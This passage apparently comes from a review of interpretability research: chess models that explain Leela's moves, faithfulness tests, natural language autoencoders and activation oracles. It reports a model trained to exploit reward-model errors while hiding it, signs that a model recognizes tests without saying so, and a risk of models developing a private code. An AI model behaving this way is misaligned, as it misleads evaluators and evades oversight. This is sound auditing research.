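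In a separate test, the players watched short stretches of games and tried to identify the AI. They succeeded in 39% of trials with LLAMIA and 72% with LLAMIA-Verb. The second stage of LLAMIA's training rewarded it for predicting the human move in 500,000 positions, although Harini and colleagues suggest that its humanlike play emerged without any training on human moves.

### Whether the state or the summary is at fault

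The comparison is between a trained bridge and a fixed text format. Throughout the second stage, training could adjust the bridge to send more of whatever improved the rewards. The text had the same format whether the task was to predict a beginner's move or to narrate a game. It was also a summary of Leela's *outputs*, the probabilities and values, rather than a description of the activation in layer 14. It could not include a future rook move or a protected square, even though researchers had already found ways to read such information from Leela's networks.

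It is also unclear how much of the output the text included. Harini and colleagues write that the text omitted the full distribution over legal moves, but they also specify that the tool returns a probability and several values for each move. If the specification is right, the text contained the distribution they consider essential for judging how interesting a puzzle is. However, the text averaged 150 tokens, which suggests a shorter list.

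Any activation can be put into text by writing out its 1,024 numbers, but a language model would probably make little use of them, and a person could make none. Both versions of the language model also had access to the position from which Leela had computed its activations, so the text version mainly lacked the results of Leela's calculations rather than facts about the board. The useful question is how much of those results ordinary sentences can convey to a reader with limited time and skill.

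LLAMIA's commentary is evidence that sentences can convey more than the standard summary did, since people judged complex positions far better after reading it than after reading LLAMIA-Verb's. The researchers propose using LLAMIA as an intermediary to read Leela's state and explain it in natural language to models that cannot accept activations. They describe this as faithful access to Leela's expertise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the state cannot be put into text faithfully.

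Besides the information missing from the text, some of the verbalization debt may come from LLAMIA-Verb failing to learn how to use the text it had. The text included Leela's values, which indicate who is winning, but LLAMIA-Verb's comments did little to help people judge complex positions. It could also have tried moves on the board and asked for a new summary after each one, but it mostly adopted Leela's top recommendation. It did so in 62% to 76% of cases on every task, even when the task was to predict a human's mistake. LLAMIA most often consulted Leela and then chose differently when predicting human moves.

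To separate the limits of language from the limits of this summary, an experiment would need text that can improve during training, as the bridge does. A third model, the writer, would receive the same 1,024 numbers and describe them in English. LLAMIA-Verb would receive the description, and the writer would be rewarded when LLAMIA-Verb did well. People would have to check that the descriptions remained ordinary English, because the two models could otherwise develop a private code. The experiment would also need a writer that received only the board, to show how much of any improvement came from better chess commentary in general.

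The researchers could then vary the length of the descriptions, say from 150 tokens to several thousand. If LLAMIA kept its lead however long and well trained the descriptions were, that would be good evidence that part of Leela's state is hard to put into words. If the gap closed, the fixed summary would have caused most of the loss. A simpler first step would be to add the probabilities of all legal moves, scores for named concepts, and the later moves that a probe finds in the activations to LLAMIA-Verb's text.

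### Using activations without reporting them

None of the six tasks required LLAMIA to describe what Leela represents. Leela's training did not reward predicting human mistakes or rating how much people enjoy a puzzle. LLAMIA's success on these tasks shows that Leela's activations contain information useful for them, but a correct answer might combine this information with the language model's knowledge of chess players. In the two language tasks, LLAMIA explained moves that people had made, so its comments, like those in Kim and colleagues' study, need not explain Leela's choices.

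The instructions also influence what LLAMIA takes from the activations. In one position with a checkmate on the back row, the researchers gave it the same 32 vectors with two different player ratings. Its attention focused on the squares involved in the checkmate when the rating was 2000, but spread to the pieces on the board when the rating was 1100. This is useful for imitating players, but a sentence from LLAMIA may reflect the kind of player it was asked about as well as Leela's state.

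LLAMIA's descriptions could also differ from Leela's actions because of the layer it reads. Sandmann and colleagues found that, in a smaller Leela network, 63.4% of the abandoned solutions were still the preferred move until the last step of the final layer. If BT4 behaves similarly, layer 14 may often contain a solution that Leela later abandons. LLAMIA might then describe the sacrifice, which would be good commentary on the position but a poor prediction of Leela's move.

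Edits like Lin and colleagues' could directly test LLAMIA's faithfulness. An experimenter could leave the board as it is and change BT4's activations so that the network represents h7 as protected by a rook, then have LLAMIA explain Leela's evaluation of the queen's capture on h7. If the explanation said that a rook protects the pawn, it would be false about the board but faithful to the edited state. If it still called the capture checkmate, it would probably have come from the board or from the language model's own knowledge of chess.

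## QUEEN: a language model that reads a chess network and explains moves

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, which the Princeton team released in October 2026. Like LLAMIA, QUEEN combines a language model with a Leela network, but it chooses and explains its own moves instead of commenting on moves that people have already played. Given a position, it writes a few paragraphs of analysis, then its best move, a short list of promising moves, an evaluation in pawns and a principal variation, the line it expects if both sides play their best moves.

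### Reading every layer

The Leela network in QUEEN, called BT5, has 15 layers and keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The language model is SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. QUEEN adds 16 blocks between SmolLM3's layers, whereas LLAMIA places its vectors among the words of the question. One of QUEEN's blocks reads the vectors that enter Leela's first layer, and each of the others reads the output of one Leela layer.

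The blocks use cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one network look things up in another. For every word or part of a word that SmolLM3 processes, a block does the following:

1. It turns SmolLM3's current vector for the word, d, into a query.
2. It turns the vector for each square j into a key and a value vⱼ.
3. It compares the query with all 64 keys and converts the results into weights wⱼ that add up to 1.
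4. It adds the weighted values to the word's vector:

d ← d + tanh(α) Σ wⱼvⱼ

The number α starts at zero, so the blocks initially have no effect on SmolLM3. As training moves α away from zero, the blocks start adding information from Leela. When SmolLM3 writes about a knight on f6, for instance, a block can give most of its weight to that square.

QUEEN can therefore draw on about a million numbers per position, compared with 1,024 for LLAMIA. Access to the early layers could matter, because McGrath and colleagues found that information about threats was easiest to read from AlphaZero's early layers and harder to read from later ones. Bhaskar and colleagues also tried a design closer to LLAMIA's, with 64 vectors placed in front of the text. This design did about as well as cross-attention on three of their four types of test question, but scored 93.2% on the hardest type, compared with 96.1%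 for cross-attention. It also required changes to SmolLM3's own weights.

### Four stages of questions

The new blocks cannot read Leela until they are trained. A program written for this training takes positions from Lichess games and generates questions with correct answers. Leela and SmolLM3 stay frozen during this phase. The questions come in four stages, and each later stage repeats some earlier questions so that the model does not forget how to answer them.

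| Stage | Example question | Answer | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current board | List all pieces on the g-file. | White pawn on g2, white bishop on g5, black pawn on g7, black king on g8 | 99.97% |
| Current moves | What pieces can check the black king? | The white bishop on d3, by moving to h7 | 98.97% |
| Future board | After the white bishop goes to h4, list all pieces on the fourth rank. | White pawn on d4, white bishop on h4 | 99.97% |
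| Future moves | After the white pawn goes from e3 to e4, what attacks or defends d5? | A white knight and pawn attack it; a black queen, knight and pawn defend it | 96.07% |

Questions about the future can involve up to eight moves.

The correct answers describe the board and not what the network represents, just as the answers to Das and colleagues' questions describe the simulated room. None of the questions is about Leela's top-ranked move or its predicted winner. SmolLM3 and the new blocks may also have computed the future positions themselves from the current board.

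### New words for squares and pieces

SmolLM3's vocabulary was a poor fit for Leela's vectors. It split the names of squares into parts inconsistently, and its vectors for "bishop" and "knight" carried associations with the church and the Middle Ages. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added 76 new words, one for each of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, and trained the new words' vectors together with the blocks.

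The new words describe the board from the side of the player to move. They distinguish the player's knight from the opponent's, instead of a white knight from a black one, and the squares have numbers instead of names like "e4". When Black is to move, the board is reflected. A program converts the words back into ordinary chess terms for human readers, but the model still sometimes calls a dark square light because of the reflection.

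Hewitt and colleagues had recommended new words for machine concepts, and QUEEN applies this idea in a modest, practical way. Each of its new words refers to something chess players can already name, so QUEEN would have to use existing words to describe a pattern that Leela uses but people don't have.

### How QUEEN learns to explain

After the four stages, the model could answer questions about the board but had not been trained on explanations. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger language model from OpenAI, explain 15,000 positions for $652.35. They kept the 8,602 explanations whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. A move counted as a mistake if Stockfish estimated that it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points compared with the best move. From this point on, training also adjusted SmolLM3's weights, but more slowly than the blocks'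 weights. The paper lists no learning rate for Leela, which presumably stayed frozen.

The resulting model wrote fluently but often recommended bad or illegal moves. To improve it, Bhaskar and colleagues adapted the Bellman update, a standard way of calculating the value of a position from the positions that can follow it. In chess, it can be written as

V(s) = maxₐ [−V(sₐ)]

where sₐ is the position after move a. The minus sign is there because it is then the opponent's turn, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. If three moves lead to positions worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent, the first is the best and the current position is worth +2.25. QUEEN's training does the same with explanations:

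1. Collect about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish.
2. Have the model explain each position and name three promising moves. If all three are bad, replace the worst with Stockfish's choice.
3. Play each of the three moves and have the model explain the positions that result.
4. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake or misjudges who is winning, start again from that position. This continues for up to five attempts, until the model can handle all three.
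5. Have another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merge the three explanations into one explanation of the original position. It has to recommend the move that the three evaluations favour, and it may not add any chess analysis of its own.
6. Compare the new principal variation with the model's earlier one at the first move where they differ. Discard the new explanation unless Stockfish prefers its move.
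7. Train the model on the explanations that remain, between 150,000 and 285,000 of them, and repeat.

The model thus learns to write immediately what it could previously write only after looking at three further positions. After seven rounds, the researchers named it QUEEN.

Before each round of training, the researchers also replaced the evaluation number in each merged explanation with Stockfish's. So when QUEEN writes that White is ahead by "approximately 0.54 pawns", it is giving the kind of number it learned from Stockfish, which may not match Leela's estimate or reflect whatever led QUEEN to its move.

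### How well it plays

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over successive rounds, with intermediate ratings of 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434 and 2559. Each rating comes from only 32 games against chess engines, so the drop from 2539 to 2434 may be chance. The median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 on the same scale, which follows Lichess ratings.

The table compares QUEEN with three large language models and with C1-4B, a small model that other researchers trained for chess. The right-hand columns show how often the first move was free of mistakes, and how often the whole principal variation was, in 1,000 puzzles and in 1,000 positions from ordinary games.

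| Model | Rating | Puzzles: first move | Puzzles: whole line | Ordinary positions: first move | Ordinary positions: whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |
| C1-4B | Lost every game | 43.2% | – | 38.8% | – |

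QUEEN's advantage is mostly in the first move. In puzzles where its first move was sound, the rest of the line was also sound 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini. QUEEN found a sound first move in more puzzles, though, so its lines may have been harder to complete. About a third of QUEEN's lines contain a mistake, which matters because the line is supposed to show the reader why the move works.

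Leela has a rating of 2987 when playing without search, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). This implies an expected score of about 0.84 points per game against QUEEN. Bhaskar and colleagues call this gap a form of verbalization debt. But QUEEN receives Leela's activations directly, so the loss could also come from the blocks or from SmolLM3. The paper does not include a version of QUEEN trained to output a move without any explanation, which would show how much of the gap is due to language.

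### What happens without Leela or the questions

To find out which parts were necessary, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested each version after it had trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations. The complete model made a sound first move in 73.9% of the puzzles. A version that received a written list of the pieces and their squares instead of Leela's activations did so in 9.7%, and a version with Leela's activations but without the four stages of questions did so in 1.3%.

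The written list gave the first version every fact about the current board, but not Leela's processing of those facts. That version also lacked the 470 million trainable parameters of the new blocks, which may account for some of the difference. The second result shows that a model that reads activations depends heavily on its training. That model had access to everything Leela had computed, but 8,402 training explanations were far too few to teach it how to use any of it.

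The 514 in Novaknown's headline is the paper's rating for the version without Leela. C1-4B and the version without the questions have the same rating. A rating of 514 is probably what the calculation returns for any model that loses all 32 games, and it is a poor measure of how weak each of the three models is.

### The weak result: chess concepts

A model can choose good moves and still explain them badly, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the explanations from 1 to 5 on three qualities: whether the moves and lines were sound, whether they used terms such as "fork" and "outpost" correctly, and whether the prose was fluent.

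| Model | Moves and lines | Chess concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The judge gives an explanation a 3 for concepts if it is generally correct but has serious errors about patterns, and a 2 if it is mostly wrong about them. QUEEN averages 2.76, which is lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's average, even though Luna's chess rating is almost 900 points below QUEEN's. The paper's conclusion that QUEEN's prose is about as coherent as the large models' holds for moves and lines but not for concepts.

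QUEEN makes such an error even in the paper's own sample. It writes that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the weakness to their training loop, which can pass such errors from one round to the next. If the model wrongly calls a move a fork, Qwen is not allowed to correct it and Stockfish checks only moves and evaluations, so the false claim becomes training data. The four stages of questions don't help much, since they cover pieces, captures and checks but no strategic ideas. QUEEN had to learn words like "outpost" from GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations, which didn't tie them to particular activations.

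The scores call for some caution because chess commentary has misled automatic judges before, and this judge was also one of the competitors and the source of QUEEN's first explanations. It did have Stockfish's three best lines to check against. No human players rated the explanations, so it is unknown whether the explanations help anyone understand a position or predict a move.

### Whose reasons the text gives

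Novaknown describes QUEEN as a model that "learned to put an engine's judgment into words". If that were right, its explanations would be translations of Leela. The researchers were worried about something similar, namely that QUEEN might simply reconstruct Leela's preferred move and attach an explanation afterwards. They collected 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, all within 3% of the best one in expected win rate, and compared the two networks' choices:

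- In 46.2% of the positions, QUEEN chose Leela's move.
- In 39.1%, it chose another of Leela's top five moves.
- In 14.7%, it chose a move outside Leela's top five.

Bhaskar and colleagues take the 53.8% disagreement as a sign that QUEEN uses Leela's representations to make its own choice. That is plausible, but a model that copied Leela's choices from an imprecise reading of its representations would also disagree often when five moves are nearly equal. The positions were selected because they had several good moves, so QUEEN and Leela probably agree much more often when only one move is good.

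Either way, QUEEN's text explains QUEEN's own move. If QUEEN picks the queen move and Leela would have advanced a pawn, describing the merits of the queen move doesn't explain why Leela preferred the pawn move. This hardly matters to someone who wants to learn chess, but for someone who wants to know what Leela will do, the explanation is about the wrong player in more than half of these positions, and the text doesn't indicate which ones.

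The test also does not show whether the reasons QUEEN gives are the ones that led it to choose the move. A model can choose a move independently of Leela and still justify it afterwards. In the sample explanation, QUEEN describes the position for a paragraph, names the best move, and then explains what is wrong with two alternatives. A language model writes from left to right, so the sentences about the alternatives cannot have influenced the move. They may still reflect comparisons made in the activations, but nobody has checked.

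A second version of QUEEN gives another reason for doubt. To show that they did not need GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers replaced its explanations with template sentences based on Stockfish's hand-written evaluation features, such as mobility and king safety. After three rounds of the loop, this version was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for QUEEN at the same point. In the sample position, both versions move the queen to c2. QUEEN's explanation includes a plan to put a rook on the d-file next. The other version's explanation says the queen move is good partly because it avoids committing the rook to the d-file too early. The two versions have different weights, so they could have chosen the same move for different reasons. But the starting texts clearly affect which reasons appear in the explanations, much as two generators trained on different views of Frogger explained the same jump differently.

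### Testing an explanation by hiding the move

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, September 2026) offers one way to examine such explanations. Parfenova had language models solve 200 endgame puzzles and explain their moves. She then removed every explicit mention of a move and had a second model guess the move from the position and the remaining text. If an explanation gives the reasons that single out a move, a reader should be able to work out which move it was.

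With GPT-4.1-mini as both player and guesser, the guess matched the original move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation. It matched the correct solution to the puzzle only 6% to 9% of the time. The first figure looks impressive, but the model may just have been making the same choice again from the same position. Two other models, tested on 50 of the puzzles with better controls, did far worse at guessing GPT-4.1-mini's moves:

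| What the guessing model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation with moves removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Almost all the useful information was in the name of the move. Without it, the reasons added little or nothing to what the guesser could get from the board.

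The explanations still affected models that read them. Parfenova measured the probability another model assigned to each legal move. In one condition, the correct move was among the model's top three in 42% of puzzles with no explanation, but in only 26% after a short explanation from a different puzzle. Familiar chess vocabulary did not guarantee quality. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned the expected ideas were easier to match to their moves (52% against 40%), but the moves were correct less often (9.2% against 14.3%).

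All the models in this study were poor chess players. Only about half of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal, and Llama returned a usable guess for only 51% of the positions when it had no explanation. A strong player might have inferred more from the same text. Parfenova also points out that the test measures whether an explanation fits a move, which is not direct evidence of what caused the move. An explanation invented afterwards could still get a perfect score.

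Nobody has yet tried the masking test on QUEEN. Ordinary positions would make the test too easy, because a strong player could guess QUEEN's move without reading the explanation. The 538 positions where QUEEN and Leela chose different moves would be more informative, because several moves are good and a player couldn't tell from the board alone which one QUEEN played. If a strong player guessed QUEEN's move more often after reading its masked explanation, the explanation would at least contain reasons specific to that move.

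### Other games and robots

Bhaskar and colleagues present their method as applicable to any field with an expert network that can't explain its decisions in words, and name games, robotics and computer use. All their experiments are in chess, though, and the method relies on things that are unusually easy to get in chess: a program that can generate millions of questions with exact answers, an environment where the model can try three actions and go back, and an evaluator as reliable as Stockfish. Go has all of these. A kitchen robot can't undo three different attempts to pick up a glass, and no program can determine with certainty which attempt was best.

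In Go, researchers have tested connecting a language model to a game-playing network, but they have not tested explanations of moves. Harini and colleagues attached their language model to KataGo, a strong Go network, and trained it on 8,000 positions to predict human moves. It was right about 48% of the time for intermediate players and 50% for strong amateurs, roughly 10 percentage points better than a version that received KataGo's output as text.

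Other work on Go suggests that the weakness with concepts would carry over. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them. Its training included no reward for using Go terms correctly, because no available model understood the terms well enough to judge their use. In one example, LoGos plays a move whose point is to cut the opponent's stones apart, but describes it vaguely as neutralizing an attack and building a solid base. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained a model so that its hidden states while reading Go commentary encode KataGo's estimate of who is winning, but a reader sees only the words, not those states.

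Recent robot systems produce explanations differently from QUEEN. *LM-X* (2026) introduces a robot controller that learns from more than 20,000 hours of robot data to predict its progress, the next event and its own uncertainty while it learns to act. Because these predictions are built into the controller from the start, there is no need to translate a trained network that cannot explain its own actions.

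Driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer show the same separation between good actions and good reasons as QUEEN. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared one such model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. The training often improved the predicted path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a critic that rewards reasoning for matching the scene, the action and its own earlier steps. The new model responded to rare, artificially edited scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. They acknowledge that even perfectly consistent reasoning would not prove that the model acts on it, because the model could still compute the action another way.

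## Natural language autoencoders: translating into text and back

QUEEN's training checks its explanations against a chess engine and later positions, but never against the activations it reads. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one model to turn an activation into a description and a second model to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training signal is the difference between the original and rebuilt activations, so the method doesn't need a dataset of activations paired with correct descriptions. They applied it to language models, so it is unclear how much of it would work on an agent that has never processed text.

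### One model writes, another rebuilds

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is a piece of text of fewer than 500 tokens. The method uses three copies of one language model:

1. The target, which stays frozen, processes a text. The researchers record its activation at one layer and one token.
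2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word's vector, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, which the researchers cut off after the layer the activation came from, reads the description. A learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

Training minimizes the average squared error

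L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

where h is the activation, z is the description that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. Perfect rebuilding gives an FVE of 1, and always returning the average gives 0.

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its weights affect the reconstruction error only through the words it samples. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each description receives a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖². Training then makes the words of the higher-reward descriptions more likely, much as it does with LLAMIA's answers.

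### Scoring descriptions of the corridor agent

The corridor agent's memory gives a small example of the score. Its hidden state at the junction is (0.7, −0.3, 0.5) after a green lamp and (−0.3, 0.7, 0.5) after a red one. If the colours are equally common, the average state is (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), and each state lies at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from it. Suppose the verbalizer tries three descriptions of the green-lamp state:

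| Description | Rebuilt vector | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The lamp was green" | (0.6, −0.2, 0.5) | −0.02 |
| "The agent is at the junction" | (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) | −0.50 |
| "The lamp was red" | (−0.2, 0.6, 0.5) | −1.62 |

The average reward is −0.71, so training makes "The lamp was green" much more likely and "The lamp was red" less likely. A verbalizer that always named the right colour would have an average error of 0.02 and an FVE of 1 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.96. One that mentioned only the junction would have an FVE of 0. (The published method first scales all activations to the same length, which this example leaves out.)

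"The agent is about to turn left" could also result in an FVE of 0.96, because the reconstructor only needs a phrase that is paired with this vector and not with the other. Even "The lamp was red" could give the same FVE if the two models learned to use "red" for the green-lamp state and "green" for the red-lamp state.

Mentioning something that never changes also doesn't improve the score. The third number adds 0.35 to the agent's value estimate, but it is 0.5 in both states, so the reconstructor can supply it without the description. A description may therefore omit a trait that a model has in every situation, just as Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned not to name a fixed secret word.

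### Keeping the text readable

The objective doesn't require the text to be English or to have its usual meaning. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary listing the features of the text that a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

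During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this style. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. The measure is the KL divergence, which belief matching also uses to compare two listeners' beliefs. Training therefore balances better rebuilding against staying close to the original style. The autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose.

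The readable style thus comes from imitating another model's guesses, based only on the text, about what the target is "thinking". Jacovi and Goldberg worried about this kind of training because it rewards explanations for sounding right. The rebuilding reward can correct the guesses, but only where a correction brings the rebuilt vector closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

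They also tested whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information did not depend on the exact wording. This is good evidence against a code hidden in punctuation or word order. But these tests might not reveal that the models had swapped the meanings of "red" and "green", since translation into French could preserve the swap.

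### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. In one conversation, they did so even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the descriptions.

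In another test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". At the line break, the description already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt both versions. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

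The number α sets the strength of the edit. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked cleanly only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and editing the activation to match made odd answers much more common. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

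The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in the descriptions for 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of tests for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rates. A conversation counted if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned testing, so the rates are useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how often the model recognizes a test. In a test involving blackmail, the descriptions showed signs of recognition in fewer cases than the model's own text did.

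The auditing test had a known correct answer. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 errors supposedly shared by the models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these errors while hiding that it was doing so. One error was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate to its recipes. A second language model, the auditor, had to discover that the trained model was knowingly exploiting these errors. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an autoencoder but no access to the training data, and in less than 3% with other tools.

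That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found, and it gave no benefit when the auditor could search the invented documents directly. The choice of layer also mattered, since the text from an autoencoder for a later layer often mentioned individual quirks but never the scoring models behind them.

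### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of the rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split descriptions into claims and check each against the text. Claims about a general theme, such as Korean historical records, were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description of a text about Korean records named a Korean chronicle that the text did not mention.

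The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than rely on single statements.

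All these checks concern the text the target was reading. Claims such as "the model is planning to mislead the user" cannot be checked this way, and their error rate could be higher or lower.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

The Activation Oracles in the hidden-word experiments follow a different approach, called LatentQA, which trains on questions with known answers. For every activation v, the question contains a placeholder, and the oracle adds v to its own activation h at that place, scaled to the same length:

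h → h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

*Activation Oracles* describes training oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. The correct answers all come from the text or its labels. When the target model was hiding a secret word, an oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals.

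Oracles are not trained to express uncertainty, so they often give an answer even without a basis for one. One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles invented a story about memorable brand names to explain a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks. Simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. The question also hints at the answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian can guess "yes", whereas an autoencoder that mentions Russian has received no such hint.

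Oracles can also answer correctly without learning anything about the target's processing. In text inversion, an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and then answers from that text, as any reader could. The test with invented people in *Activation Oracles* guards against this because the text contains only a person's name. The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, so they can sometimes do more than recover the text, but not reliably.

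Vague answers are another problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of it to the training questions, many of which encourage guessing because their answers probably aren't in the activations. To create new questions, they split each piece of a model's written reasoning in two and had a language model write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the first half's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with three other changes, the new questions raised an overall score, on which 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

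Asking repeatedly also helps. In the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of those answers were right, but they discarded about four fifths of the cases. They report that even the improved oracles hallucinate frequently.

### Better rebuilding, but not always better descriptions

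Later studies tested whether autoencoders can describe more than the text the target has just read. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used word analogies. They combined a model's activations for three words, for example "king" minus "man" plus "woman". No text had produced the resulting vector, yet the description named the expected fourth word ("queen") 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. It almost never named the subtracted word. The verbalizer was therefore responding to directions in the activations and not only guessing at a familiar text.

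The same researchers gave autoencoders the difference between a model's activations before and after further training, to see whether the descriptions would reveal the purpose of that training. For three models trained on harmful advice, an auditor using the descriptions scored an average of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 using Activation Oracles, 3.55 using an earlier method and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The descriptions usually began with a label for the style of text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing.

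In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) examined facts that a model can represent but not report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to guess a blog author's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. It was almost always more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the document. However, the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen3-8B could not report but a more capable model could infer from the document.

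They also tracked the scores on these and several other tasks over 500 rounds of training. Every score improved greatly in the first 100. After that, the descriptions became less likely to name the period of a book or a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, even though the rebuilding error kept falling. Once the descriptions contain the basics, the reward can favour details that help rebuild the vector more accurately over details an auditor would want.

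An autoencoder can improve its score by copying the text, which explains nothing. One that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64. The autoencoder itself reached about 0.8, so a short quotation alone could produce a large part of that score.

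Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by using a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. The descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training, but doing it for only the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with little damage to other scores. However, the language model compared the claims with the text, so this reward penalizes faithful reports of the target's own mistakes, as does the training of Das and colleagues' decoder.

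The results on predicting behaviour are the least encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing cite an earlier experiment on predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's answer. Several methods that read activations, including autoencoders, did no better than the written transcript alone. In their own test, the task was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised the score. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

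### Identifying a state without explaining it

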